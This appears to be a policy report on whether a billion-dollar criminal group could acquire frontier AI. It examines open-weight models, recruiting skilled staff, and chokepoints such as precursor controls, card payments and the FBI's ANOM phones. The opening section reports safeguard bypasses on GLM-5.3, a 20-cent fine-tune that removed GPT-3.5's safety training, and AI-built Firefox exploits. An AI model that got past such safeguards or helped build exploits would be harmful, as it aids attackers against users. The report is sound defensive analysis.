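Uren argues that open models are already good enough for routine hacking and are improving quickly. He expects that everyone will be able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to put less effort into export bans and safeguards and more into defence.

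Events since he wrote in June partly support his view. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, was strong at building complete attack programs on its own, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of the paper's tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, had also assessed the model's hacking abilities and ranked it first among open models.

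GLM-5.3 may still have been weaker than Mythos Preview. If Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months is measured from GLM-5.3's release, the model was about as good as the closed models of January or February, which came before Mythos Preview. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April.

Uren's argument also depends on the lag staying short, as it has for two years. But some open developers have relied on distilling closed models, and the companies that provide those models are trying to stop them. If these companies succeed, or if chip shortages slow the open developers, criminals may have to wait longer.

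Developers could also stop publishing weights. Epoch AI's records show that Meta, whose Llama models helped make open weights popular, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. Other developers still publish, however. Amazon released the weights of a large model, Ergo, on 1 December, and Mozilla reports that the US government considered a ban on open models this year and decided against it. Even if every developer stopped today, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain in circulation. It would be about a year behind the frontier by September 2027 and would continue to fall further behind.

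How dangerous an old model remains depends on its target. People get better at spotting fraud only slowly, so a message that would have fooled someone last year may well fool someone else this year. Software can improve much faster. Early users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and once people install the fixes, a criminal with an equally good model can no longer exploit those flaws.

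But publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked out attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000. Such an attack stops working once a computer has the update, so faster delivery would help, but the same model can be used again on each new fix that is published before it is delivered.

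In the autumn of 2026, there was a wave of serious software flaws that some people called "Black October". It led Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, to reconsider his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He treats the wave as the moment when AI's risks to computer security began to materialise. He also reads reports of overworked emergency teams as a sign that the system is working, since more people are repairing software. The number of disclosed flaws reflects defenders' work as well as attackers' opportunities, so a rise doesn't show which side is winning.

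Uren is right that controls on closed models can't keep a given ability from criminals for long, but they can delay it, and AISI argues that defenders can use the delay to prepare. "Moot" is therefore too strong a word. The trade in stolen access to Claude also suggests that many criminals think closed models are worth the effort of getting, even though free ones are available.

### The case for publishing weights

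A hospital or a government can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential data to a foreign company. It can adapt the model to its needs, and the developer can't withdraw the model. Researchers also need access to weights for some kinds of safety work.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that only 30 countries host public cloud sites with AI chips, so smaller open models are one of the few ways many other countries can have their own AI. He argues that restricting open models would push users towards informal channels and unsupervised suppliers. He also points out that closed models can be tampered with. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents.

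Open models also help defenders directly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

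Both have a point. Hugging Face has expert engineers who can put a new model to work in an emergency, while most hospitals would have to wait for a supplier to do it. The benefits of openness also go well beyond security, and a ban would take them away from millions of lawful users while criminals kept the copies they already had. Gomes's case is weaker for future models with new and dangerous abilities, because nobody has copies of those yet.

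### What the test group could download

The best model the test group could download is about three months behind today's best in general ability and perhaps half a year behind in hacking. That would be plenty for most fraud and for attacks on poorly defended companies, though perhaps not for attacks on well-defended ones.

The group could download a model as good as the best of a year ago, since even the longest lag in the table is less than 12 months. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest closed models at the end of 2025. The group could download the file legally, and the servers to run it would cost only a tiny part of its budget.

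At that level the $1 billion gives the group little advantage in quality over a much poorer gang, which can download the same model and rent a server by the hour. The money would mainly let the group use more servers to run more frauds and attacks at once.

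## Recruiting, buying or coercing skilled people

A criminal group can use an open-weight model with little expert help, but it would need engineers to train a large model or to get a stolen one working well. Papers and manuals contain some of what these engineers know. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. An engineer who has trained large models may recognise from a small change in a graph that a run is about to fail, and know which likely cause to check first. A newcomer who has read the same papers may lose weeks of computing time.

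A group can hire a skilled team, pay an insider for his employer's secrets, or force skilled people to work. A hired team brings its experience. An insider who sells files does not pass on his experience unless the buyer also pays him to explain them. People forced to work have the necessary skill but little reason to use it well.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The closest precedent for the test group is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement with no government backing. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. A US Senate staff statement, reproduced in *The Aum Shinrikyo yoga cult* (2013), put Aum's assets at more than $1 billion and described its efforts to recruit scientists in Japan, Russia and elsewhere. Aum therefore had about as much money as the test group.

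The fullest account of the Aum Shinrikyo cult's weapons work is the CNAS study *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). It is based largely on interviews with former senior members, some of whom had been sentenced to death. The interviews took place more than a decade after the events, and the head of the biological programme refused to take part.

Aum's leaders included several well-educated people. Hideo Murai, who directed much of the weapons work, had studied physics and worked in research at Kobe Steel. Tomomasa Nakagawa was a doctor. Seiichi Endo had done research on viruses at Kyoto University, and Masami Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Tsuchiya reportedly joined because Aum had better laboratories than his university, according to a Senate staff report archived by the Federation of American Scientists. Danzig and colleagues instead describe him having an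 out-of-body experience at an Aum yoga session and later escaping to the group after his parents shut him in their house. The difference matters here because a criminal recruiter could offer a good laboratory but not a religious calling.

Endo's biological programme failed. In 1990 he tried to produce botulinum toxin, an extremely strong poison. Aum made perhaps 450 tonnes of liquid and sprayed it near the Imperial Palace, two American naval bases and other targets without harming anyone. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 Aum sprayed anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines. Members of the project apparently knew this but believed that Endo had made the strain deadly by genetic engineering, and he blamed the sprayer when the attacks failed.

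Tsuchiya did much better with sarin. Working mainly from published literature, he made 10 to 20 grams within about a month of setting up his equipment in June 1993, and had three kilograms by December. In June 1994 Aum used sarin from his laboratory to attack the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people.

Aum's leaders wanted 70 tonnes of sarin. They built a factory with computerised controls and put about 100 members to work there. The United Nations later estimated its cost at $30 million. The factory never produced any sarin. Nakagawa blamed the two men in charge, who lacked experience of large projects and tried to repeat a laboratory process at industrial scale. Hurried welding led to leaks, and a serious accident followed in July 1994. Another leader, Fumihiro Joyu, tried and failed to hire a Russian chemical engineer who had made sarin before.

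### Why the money was not enough

Danzig and colleagues give four reasons why Aum did better at chemistry than at biology. A chemist can learn more from books, the engineering is more widely understood, the materials were easier to buy under a plausible pretext, and a chemist can test the product within an hour. Endo never found out for certain what was wrong with his biological product. When the study came out, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

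Training an AI model is more like chemistry in most of these respects. Researchers have published a great deal about it, and an engineer can measure a model's errors during training. But Aum's factory shows the risk of judging a group by what it can do on a small scale. Training a small model on eight chips doesn't involve keeping 10,000 of them working together.

Aum's secrecy made its shortage of skill worse. Its leaders could not advertise for specialists, so they picked whichever trusted member seemed closest to what they needed. As a result, a virus researcher was assigned to grow bacteria. The leaders also preferred to make equipment instead of buying it, and their sprayers leaked and broke down.

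Rank distorted their decisions too. Endo's high rank helped him keep his programme going after repeated failures. Tsuchiya was far more capable but had little power. By his own account, his superiors forced him to use an inferior method for one stage of the sarin process, and one of them scolded him when he objected.

Fear of the police slowed Aum, though the police did not stop it. Members dismantled their early weapons facilities after police arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990. In January 1995, they destroyed their stock of sarin after a newspaper reported traces of it near the factory. The sarin they then used on the subway was made in a hurry and was only about half as pure as the sarin they had used in Matsumoto.

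Danzig and colleagues see the case mainly as a warning, because Aum kept trying after every failure and eventually killed people. Nakagawa thought Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, puts more weight on the obstacles. He argues in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that Endo would probably have failed at a later step even if he had obtained dangerous bacteria, though a less clumsy group might do better.

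Persistence would be worth less to a group that wanted frontier AI, since sarin made three years late would have been just as deadly.

### Conti's payroll

Aum recruited believers and then looked for skills among them, whereas Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, hired people for their skills, much as a software company does. In February 2022 Conti declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and someone responded by leaking tens of thousands of its internal messages.

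The messages describe an organisation with about 65 to 100 salaried staff, including programmers, testers, hackers and recruiters. Many programmers earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month for a five-day week. Managers fined people who missed work and had to replace many who left. Recruiters found candidates on ordinary Russian job sites and told some of them that the company made software for security testers, so new employees did not always know who they were working for.

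Chainalysis estimated that Conti took at least $180 million from its victims in 2021. Paying a hundred people $2,000 a month would have cost $2.4 million over the year, little more than 1 per cent of what it took.

Conti is the best evidence that criminals can recruit and manage a technical staff. But the skills it needed were common in Russia, where its pay was reasonable by local standards and the authorities rarely pursued gangs that attacked foreigners. The test group would need people with much rarer skills and would not have that protection. Conti's size also made it vulnerable, because one person with access to its chat servers could expose almost everyone. The gang stopped operating under that name within months of its chats being leaked.

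### The Zetas' engineers

The Zetas, a Mexican cartel founded by deserters from the army's special forces, used both hired and captive specialists. From about 2006 they built a private radio network across much of Mexico, with antennas and repeaters on remote hills, so lookouts could report the movements of soldiers and rivals. José Luis Del Toro Estrada, a radio specialist who later pleaded guilty in the United States, ran much of the work. In late 2011 the Mexican military said it had seized 167 antennas and more than 1,400 radios in four northern states.

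The cartel also appears to have kidnapped people to build and maintain the network. The Mexican news site Animal Político counted at least 36 engineers and technicians abducted between 2008 and 2012. Nine of them worked for the telephone company Nextel and disappeared from the border city of Nuevo Laredo in June 2009. In several cases the families never received a ransom demand, which suggests that the kidnappers wanted the men's skills. None of the 36 had been found when the site published its count, so nobody knows how many of them worked on the radios.

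Force works better for building a radio network than for training an AI model. A guard with no technical knowledge can tell whether a radio works, but not whether a captive engineer has sabotaged the training data or is having the usual difficulties. The engineer would also need a computer, and probably an internet connection that he could use to call for help. Holding dozens of people for a year or more requires territory where the police are absent or corrupt. The Zetas had such territory, and the Prince Group allegedly had it for its scam compounds, but the test group does not.

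### What an insider can sell

Buying secrets from one employee is cheaper than hiring a team. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology. In 2023 he founded Zhisuan, a Chinese company that proposed to train large models. Prosecutors said Zhisuan's documents included plans to copy and improve Google's computing platform, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

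A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not prove that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding was sentenced to one year less a day for the thefts and has appealed. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese companies linked to him, and Beijing objected (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

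The employee took thousands of pages from Google in a feeble effort, so a careful thief might take more. The case is evidence that an employee can take documents, but not that his new company, Zhisuan, could use them, because the theft convictions did not depend on whether it ever built anything. Like Khan's stolen centrifuge plans, the documents could save a competent team time but could not replace one.

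Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes how he stole at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* adds that the broker paid him for "follow-on support", so the broker gained access to some of his tacit knowledge without having to employ him.

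A court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison for the thefts, which he admitted cost his employer $35 million. He reportedly made $1.3 million from them, so an insider may sell a secret for a small fraction of its value. The test group could afford hundreds of payments of that size, though each approach to an employee would risk alerting the company.

### Employees who are not who they claim to be

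North Korea places its own people in foreign companies by having them apply for remote jobs under false or stolen identities. Christina Chapman, an American, kept many of these workers' company laptops at her home in Arizona so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme got workers into more than 300 American companies and earned over $17 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison.

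Most of these workers seem to want the salary, but some also steal data. In June 2025 the Department of Justice announced that people in one scheme had accessed the files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and taken export-controlled technical data.

The test group could easily make the false papers. It would have more trouble finding applicants who could pass a technical interview at a leading AI company and then do the job, because it lacks people with those skills. AI can help an unqualified applicant, as it has helped the North Koreans, but a new remote employee would probably not get access to the weights of an unreleased model.

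### Staffing a frontier project

The technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was based, credits about 200 people, and Meta's report on its Llama 3 models names more than 200 core contributors. Not all of them were famous or very experienced. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that he hired many recent graduates of Chinese universities. But they learned on the job, with thousands of chips to practise on and several earlier models to build on.

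Such a project needs people who can prepare the data, design and interpret experiments, carry out the post-training, and keep a very large cluster running. The last skill is hard to practise without access to such a cluster. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. Most were hardware faults. A team that took half a day to recover from each one would have spent about 210 days on recovery alone.

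Skilled people are expensive to recruit. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated that research staff, including the value of their shares, accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of the models it examined. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees received an average of about $1.5 million in shares in 2025.

The test group's plan for a 23-megawatt data centre left it about $120 million for staff and experiments. A hundred engineers at $500,000 a year would cost about $88 million over the 21-month project. At $1.5 million a year they would cost more than $260 million, and the group would have to buy a smaller data centre. Shares in the group would be worthless to anyone who knew what it was, and the best researchers can already become rich legally.

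A network would do better to set up a front company and hire less prominent engineers who knew nothing about the owners. Barnett's point that governments would struggle to recruit top researchers in secret applies less here, because nobody would have to disappear. Engineers often leave large companies for little-known start-ups. But experienced candidates would ask who had invested, what the product was and why they had never heard of the founders.

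Every employee could also become an informant. If each of the 100 had, as an illustration, an independent 1 per cent chance per year of discovering the truth and reporting it, the chance of at least one report over 21 months would be about 83 per cent. Aum avoided this problem by relying on a few trusted members, but this left it with less skill to draw on.

The group would need only a few competent people to run an open-weight or stolen model, and Conti's experience suggests a criminal employer could find them.

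### Whether AI can replace the experts

Sperisen and colleagues found that AI systems already reduce the need for specialists in hacking. If the same happened in AI research, a few people with a good model might do the work of a large team.

METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, ran an early test of this in 2024. It gave AI agents and 61 human experts the same seven research-engineering problems, such as making a program run faster on AI chips. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Today's agents can work productively for much longer, so the experts may no longer lead on problems of that length.

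Barnett warns that AI systems able to automate research would make controls on human researchers far less effective. Anthropic thinks such systems could plausibly arrive as soon as early 2027. With them, the test group would also have fewer employees who might go to the police. If the group used a model running on a provider's servers, the provider's logs would record its activity, but it could instead use an open-weight model some months behind the frontier.

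An agent could check its scores on METR's problems quickly and cheaply. A large training run offers fewer chances to learn from mistakes, because some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together, and each failed attempt may cost millions of dollars. Leading developers also keep many of their methods secret, so a public model may never have learned them. Somebody still has to choose between the plans an AI system proposes, and that person may lack the expertise to choose well. Aum's leaders, for example, overruled a capable chemist who knew more than they did.

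AI could probably replace much of a 100-person team, and that share is likely to grow. AI would help the test group train a decent model with fewer people, but it would not bring the group much closer to the frontier, because the leading companies have newer AI systems, more chips and their own experts.

### What has worked against recruitment

Vetting, which means checking people before giving them access, is the most obvious defence. It works best against false identities. A North Korean worker would find it much harder to deceive a company that meets applicants in person and hands over the laptop itself. Vetting is weaker against someone with a genuine record who later decides to sell secrets. Lawfare reports that Williams had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he joined the private sector, a background that would reassure most employers.

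Monitoring after hiring can catch people whom vetting missed. In July 2024 the American security company KnowBe4 hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. He turned out to be a North Korean using a stolen identity. The company's security software raised an alarm when he began loading malicious programs onto his new laptop, and KnowBe4 says he never got into its systems.

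Dividing access limits what any one person can sell. A developer can let engineers use a model without letting them copy its weights, or require two people to approve a transfer. These rules are harder to apply to outsiders, such as the contractor whose access let strangers use Mythos Preview. There is little public evidence of how many thefts these measures have prevented, because thefts that never happen don't produce court cases. The measures also slow down work, as Aum found when it kept its secrets within a small circle.

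Governments have tried paying weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of these scientists had tiny or unpaid salaries, and Western officials feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began work in 1994. A sister centre opened in Kyiv. The two centres gave grants for civilian research and paid much of the money directly to the scientists.

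The best evidence that Western grants helped deter Russian scientists from working for rogue states comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber's survey of 602 physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Iraq or Syria. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less willing. The survey measured only stated willingness, and grant winners may have had better prospects even without the grants.

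Some of the money also went to scientists it was not meant for. In 2007 Congress's Government Accountability Office examined a similar programme run by the US Energy Department and found that more than half of the scientists in the projects it reviewed had not claimed any weapons experience. There is also no known link between the Moscow centre and Aum's failure to hire a Russian engineer in 1994. Russia left the centre in 2015, and the centre's headquarters moved to Kazakhstan.

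The grants cost little because the scientists were poor. Governments could not outbid OpenAI for a leading AI researcher, and would not need to while OpenAI paid him well. Similar grants today would make more sense for capable engineers with few legal job options, such as those who lose their jobs in a downturn or live where salaries are low. Conti recruited its programmers from people like these and paid them less than $2,000 a month.

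## Chokepoints that have worked against clandestine trade

Governments struggle to control the supply of engineers because thousands of capable people could do the work. They have had more success with chokepoints. A step in a clandestine trade is a chokepoint if the buyer needs it, only a few parties control it, and substitutes are slow to appear. A chemical that only four factories make is not a chokepoint if drug makers can switch to a different chemical within a week.

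Closing a chokepoint usually delays buyers, raises the price they pay, or exposes them to the police, but it seldom stops the trade for good. Disrupting supply can conflict with exposing buyers, because police who arrest a supplier lose the chance to watch his customers. The effects also depend on the buyer. A price rise like the one Russia faces under sanctions may ruin the plans of a small gang but not those of a group with $1 billion, and exposure is worse for a gang than for a state.

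### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Drug makers can produce methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients in cold medicines. These chemicals are called precursors because they become part of the finished drug. A small illegal laboratory can make the drug but not the precursors, which require a complex industrial process. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, note that few producers make them, so controls on their sale have a chance of working.

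In mid-1995 the American authorities disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors, and an important part of the effort was closing a company that had been diverting them to drug makers. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. The paper found no sign of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

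The shortage did not last. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests had nearly returned to their earlier levels within eighteen months.

The closure may not have caused the whole shortage, because a federal law that tightened controls on ephedrine tablets took effect in the same year. *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed the research on such controls and counted the closure and the law as separate successes. One study found that purity fell by 70 percentage points after the closure, and another found a fall of 68 points after the law. Both studies probably measured much the same shortage, so it is hard to say how much the closure or the law achieved alone.

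### Why most precursor controls failed

Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies of 37 controls and judged that 14 of the controls had worked. These included both company closures and five of the ten controls on wholesale trade, but only seven of the 25 controls on retail sales. Even the retail count overstates their success, because some of the seven closed small laboratories without making the drug scarcer.

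Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states limited how much a customer could buy of cold medicines that can be used to make methamphetamine, and most also required buyers to show identification. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent and domestic production by about 25 per cent. They found no rise in the drug's price or fall in its use, probably because more of it came from Mexico.

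A later study by Freylejer and Orr, which the review includes, did find that prices rose by 30 to 55 per cent, with the smallest increases near the Mexican border. It also found that the laws more than doubled American producers' costs, but that imports prevented most of the price rise this would have caused. Although the two studies differ on prices, both found that buyers had another source.

Drug makers also exploited gaps in the rules. The first federal law, in 1988, regulated the precursors as bulk powder but not as tablets. A 1993 law covered ephedrine tablets, and a 1996 law covered more products but exempted blister packs. According to Dobkin and colleagues, each federal measure led producers to switch to whatever was still unregulated.

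Other controls covered chemicals that drug makers did not use. In 2005 the United States regulated mixtures containing acetic anhydride, a chemical used to make heroin, with no visible effect on the heroin market. Producers generally used the pure chemical, which an earlier law already covered. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that the rule may still have kept producers from switching to the mixtures later, which is possible but very hard to test.

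Controls can also hurt amateurs most, leaving more capable producers to take their place. In the Czech Republic, small producers had long dominated the methamphetamine market. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found that tighter rules did not reduce arrests or poisonings, while organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved. In the United States, *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* reports that by 2010 most of the available methamphetamine was made by a different method, which Mexican manufacturers used to produce a purer drug on a larger scale.

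The longest-lasting success in the review was against cocaine. In 2006 the United States regulated sodium permanganate, which cocaine producers had begun using in place of a chemical that was already controlled. The price of cocaine doubled, and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32 per cent. Studies that followed the market for five to eight years found little or no recovery. Cocaine producers have fewer alternative chemicals than methamphetamine producers and cannot move their operations as easily.

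The reviewers themselves want more evidence for such a large effect. Other countries that get their cocaine from South America should also have had a shortage, but nobody has yet shown that they did.

### The banks behind spam

A spammer who advertises counterfeit pills or software needs a web address, a server, a supplier and a way to take customers' money. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) investigated which of these would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, bought goods from the advertised sites, and traced the payments. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

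The supply of web addresses was also concentrated, with a single Russian company having registered almost 40 per cent of them. But web addresses were not a chokepoint, because a spammer who lost one could quickly buy another elsewhere, often for less than a dollar. A new bank account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept a spammer as a customer. Sellers also depended on Visa and Mastercard, the only two card networks that reached enough Western shoppers. Card payments therefore met all three conditions for a chokepoint.

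Software companies and drug makers soon put the idea into practice. An investigator would buy something from a suspect site for a few tens of dollars, find out which bank had received the money, and complain to the card network, which could fine the bank. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked 40 sales operations over two years. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The seller could also lose the money the bank had held back to cover refunds, in many cases more than $1 million.

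The sellers of counterfeit software suffered most. Microsoft began its complaints in November 2011, and Savage (2013) reports that 90 per cent of the operations closed and that new ones were quickly shut down. One leading spammer wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for such software. A Latvian bank that some of the sellers used got into trouble at about the same time, which must have added to the disruption but does not explain why their new accounts at other banks kept closing.

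Online pharmacies withstood complaints better than software sellers did. McCoy and colleagues looked at 32 pharmacy accounts that stopped working after complaints. In 25 cases the seller took the next payment through a different bank, and in only four could the researchers no longer buy anything, compared with six out of 16 for software. Even among accounts that stopped working without a complaint, 18 per cent led to no further successful purchase, so a single complaint usually made a seller change banks rather than close. The campaign against software worked because the complainant pursued every seller and every new account. The pharmacies were a bigger and more profitable business, and the complaints against them were less thorough.

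The surviving sellers adapted in several ways:

- Many pharmacies disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. The share of pharmacy payments in the wrong category rose from about 10 per cent in 2010 to nearly 70 per cent in the study's last two months.
- Two software sellers stopped offering the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds to object, and kept their accounts.
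- Some pharmacies demanded identity documents from new customers to keep investigators out. One spammer said that only about a tenth of his orders then went through.

By 2016, according to McCoy (2016), payment processors that served counterfeiters were sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

Bitcoin did not save these businesses, because ordinary customers did not want to use it. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found the same reluctance in the leaked records of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted vDOS's access to PayPal, customers who had paid through regulated services were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin.

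Payment would be a much weaker chokepoint against AI chip smugglers than against spammers. Spammers need thousands of casual shoppers, who give up if paying is inconvenient, but a chip smuggler may need only one client, who has already decided to break the law and will take the trouble to pay through a front company or in cryptocurrency.

### A phone company run by the FBI

Police can also secretly take control of a supplier and leave it open. The FBI did this with ANOM, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. The idea came from its case against an earlier company, Phantom Secure. According to American University, the FBI persuaded a Phantom Secure employee to become an informant and act as the front for a new business.

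To get criminals to trust ANOM, the FBI then manipulated well-known criminals into promoting the phones. Andrew Young, a former lead prosecutor on the operation, said that companies in this market routinely hacked competitors to discredit them, so ANOM also had to look credible to people who were used to such attacks.

Criminals sold more than 12,000 ANOM devices to over 300 syndicates in more than 100 countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The FBI could record what the users wrote. When the police ended the operation in 2021, they made more than 500 arrests in two days. CBS News' *Heavy blow against organized crime* put total arrests at 800 and reported that police had dismantled more than 50 drug laboratories. The higher figure is about one arrest for every 15 phones, though some of those arrested may not have owned one.

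Prosecutors in San Diego charged 17 people with distributing ANOM encrypted phones. All eight who had been extradited when the U.S. Department of Justice published *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty* had pleaded guilty. One of the 17, Osemah Elhassen of Sydney, was sentenced to 63 months in prison, according to the department's *Distributor of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Sentenced to 63 Months in Prison*.

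The FBI's encrypted phone operation depended on customers being unable to tell an honest supplier from a fake one. The phones were not a chokepoint in the ordinary sense, since criminals could have bought from another company or used a free messaging app, but that mattered little because the FBI wanted people to keep buying.

The test group would have the same difficulty if it hired a chip smuggler or bought stolen access to a model. It could inspect a server on delivery, but it could not rule out that the broker was working for the police. Sellers of stolen access to Claude have already cheated other criminals, and an investigator could make similar false offers to identify buyers.

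A trap like this is hard to repeat. Once the police had announced the ANOM arrests, criminals knew that an encrypted phone company might belong to the FBI. That suspicion may still help the police, because criminals who distrust their suppliers have to spend more time checking them and may turn down genuine offers.

### Tip-offs and informants in the nuclear trade

The evidence on nuclear controls comes from individual cases, because nobody has a price series for smuggled centrifuges. These cases suggest that a supplier's tip-off is most useful when the goods have few innocent uses and the seller knows its regular customers. A firm that sells a rare component to a dozen laboratories will notice an order from an unknown trading company, while the firm that sold ordinary aluminium for Libya's centrifuges had much less reason to suspect a problem.

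Informants were useful against Khan's network because Libya's order involved many people who knew enough to be worth recruiting. Khan could not easily replace these people because he relied on those he had known for years. A gang that bought one server through one broker would give investigators far fewer people to recruit.

The seizure of Libya's centrifuge parts in 2003 depended on earlier intelligence work, because customs officers cannot open every container that passes through a port. It also required help from other governments, since the ship was German-owned and docked in Italy.

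Waiting for the right shipment let the network go on supplying Libya. The delay was reasonable in that case because Libya was years away from a weapon, and the intelligence agencies had time to learn who else was involved. Waiting would be riskier with a stolen AI model, which a gang could copy as soon as it arrived.

### How long the effects lasted

| What the authorities or companies controlled | Effect | Duration | How the traders adapted |
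|---|---|---|---|
| Methamphetamine precursors, United States, 1995 | Price tripled; purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent | About four months for price and eighteen for purity | Switched to unregulated sources |
| Cold medicines, 35 American states, 2004 to 2006 | 36 per cent fewer laboratories; no fall in use | No shortage to measure | Imported more from Mexico |
| Sodium permanganate, United States, 2006 | Cocaine price doubled; past-year use fell by 32 per cent | At least seven years | No clear adaptation found |
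| Card payments for counterfeit software, from 2011 | 90 per cent of operations closed | At least a year | Tried other banks and payment methods; dropped some brands |
| Card payments for online pharmacies, from 2011 | Some closures; most moved to new banks | Often only until the seller found another bank | Disguised payments and screened out investigators |
| ANOM phones, until 2021 | 800 arrests | One operation | Not measured |
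| Libya's centrifuge parts, 2003 | Five containers seized | Libya gave up its programme within three months | One broker claimed that other shipments still arrived |

Even large effects could be short-lived. The 1995 shortage was among the most severe in any of these markets, but prices returned to normal in a few months because methamphetamine producers found new sources. The campaign against counterfeit software worked for longer because someone kept shutting down substitutes as they appeared. A company will pay for that work only as long as the counterfeits threaten its sales.

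Drug users and spammers also need a constant supply, so even a short interruption hurts them. An AI server, however, can run for years, so a gang that already has one will hardly notice a shortage, and a gang without one can wait until the shortage ends.

Waiting sets back only a group that wants to stay at the frontier. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will grow about elevenfold in eighteen months, the time methamphetamine purity took to recover.

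### The networks that nobody caught

Court cases and seizures cover only the networks that got caught, which may be unusually careless. If half of all smuggling networks were careful and half careless, and police caught 5 per cent of the careful ones and 50 per cent of the careless ones, about nine in ten known cases would involve careless networks. Anyone who studied those cases would learn a lot about smugglers' mistakes but very little about how the best networks work.

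The authorities' disclosures have a similar bias. The FBI had good reason to publicise ANOM, but a police force whose fake company attracted no customers would probably keep quiet about it. Academic research is uneven too. Of the 26 studies in the precursor review, 20 come from the United States and 23 concern methamphetamine. None examines in depth how strictly the authorities enforced the rules, so they cannot show whether a failed control was badly designed or poorly enforced.

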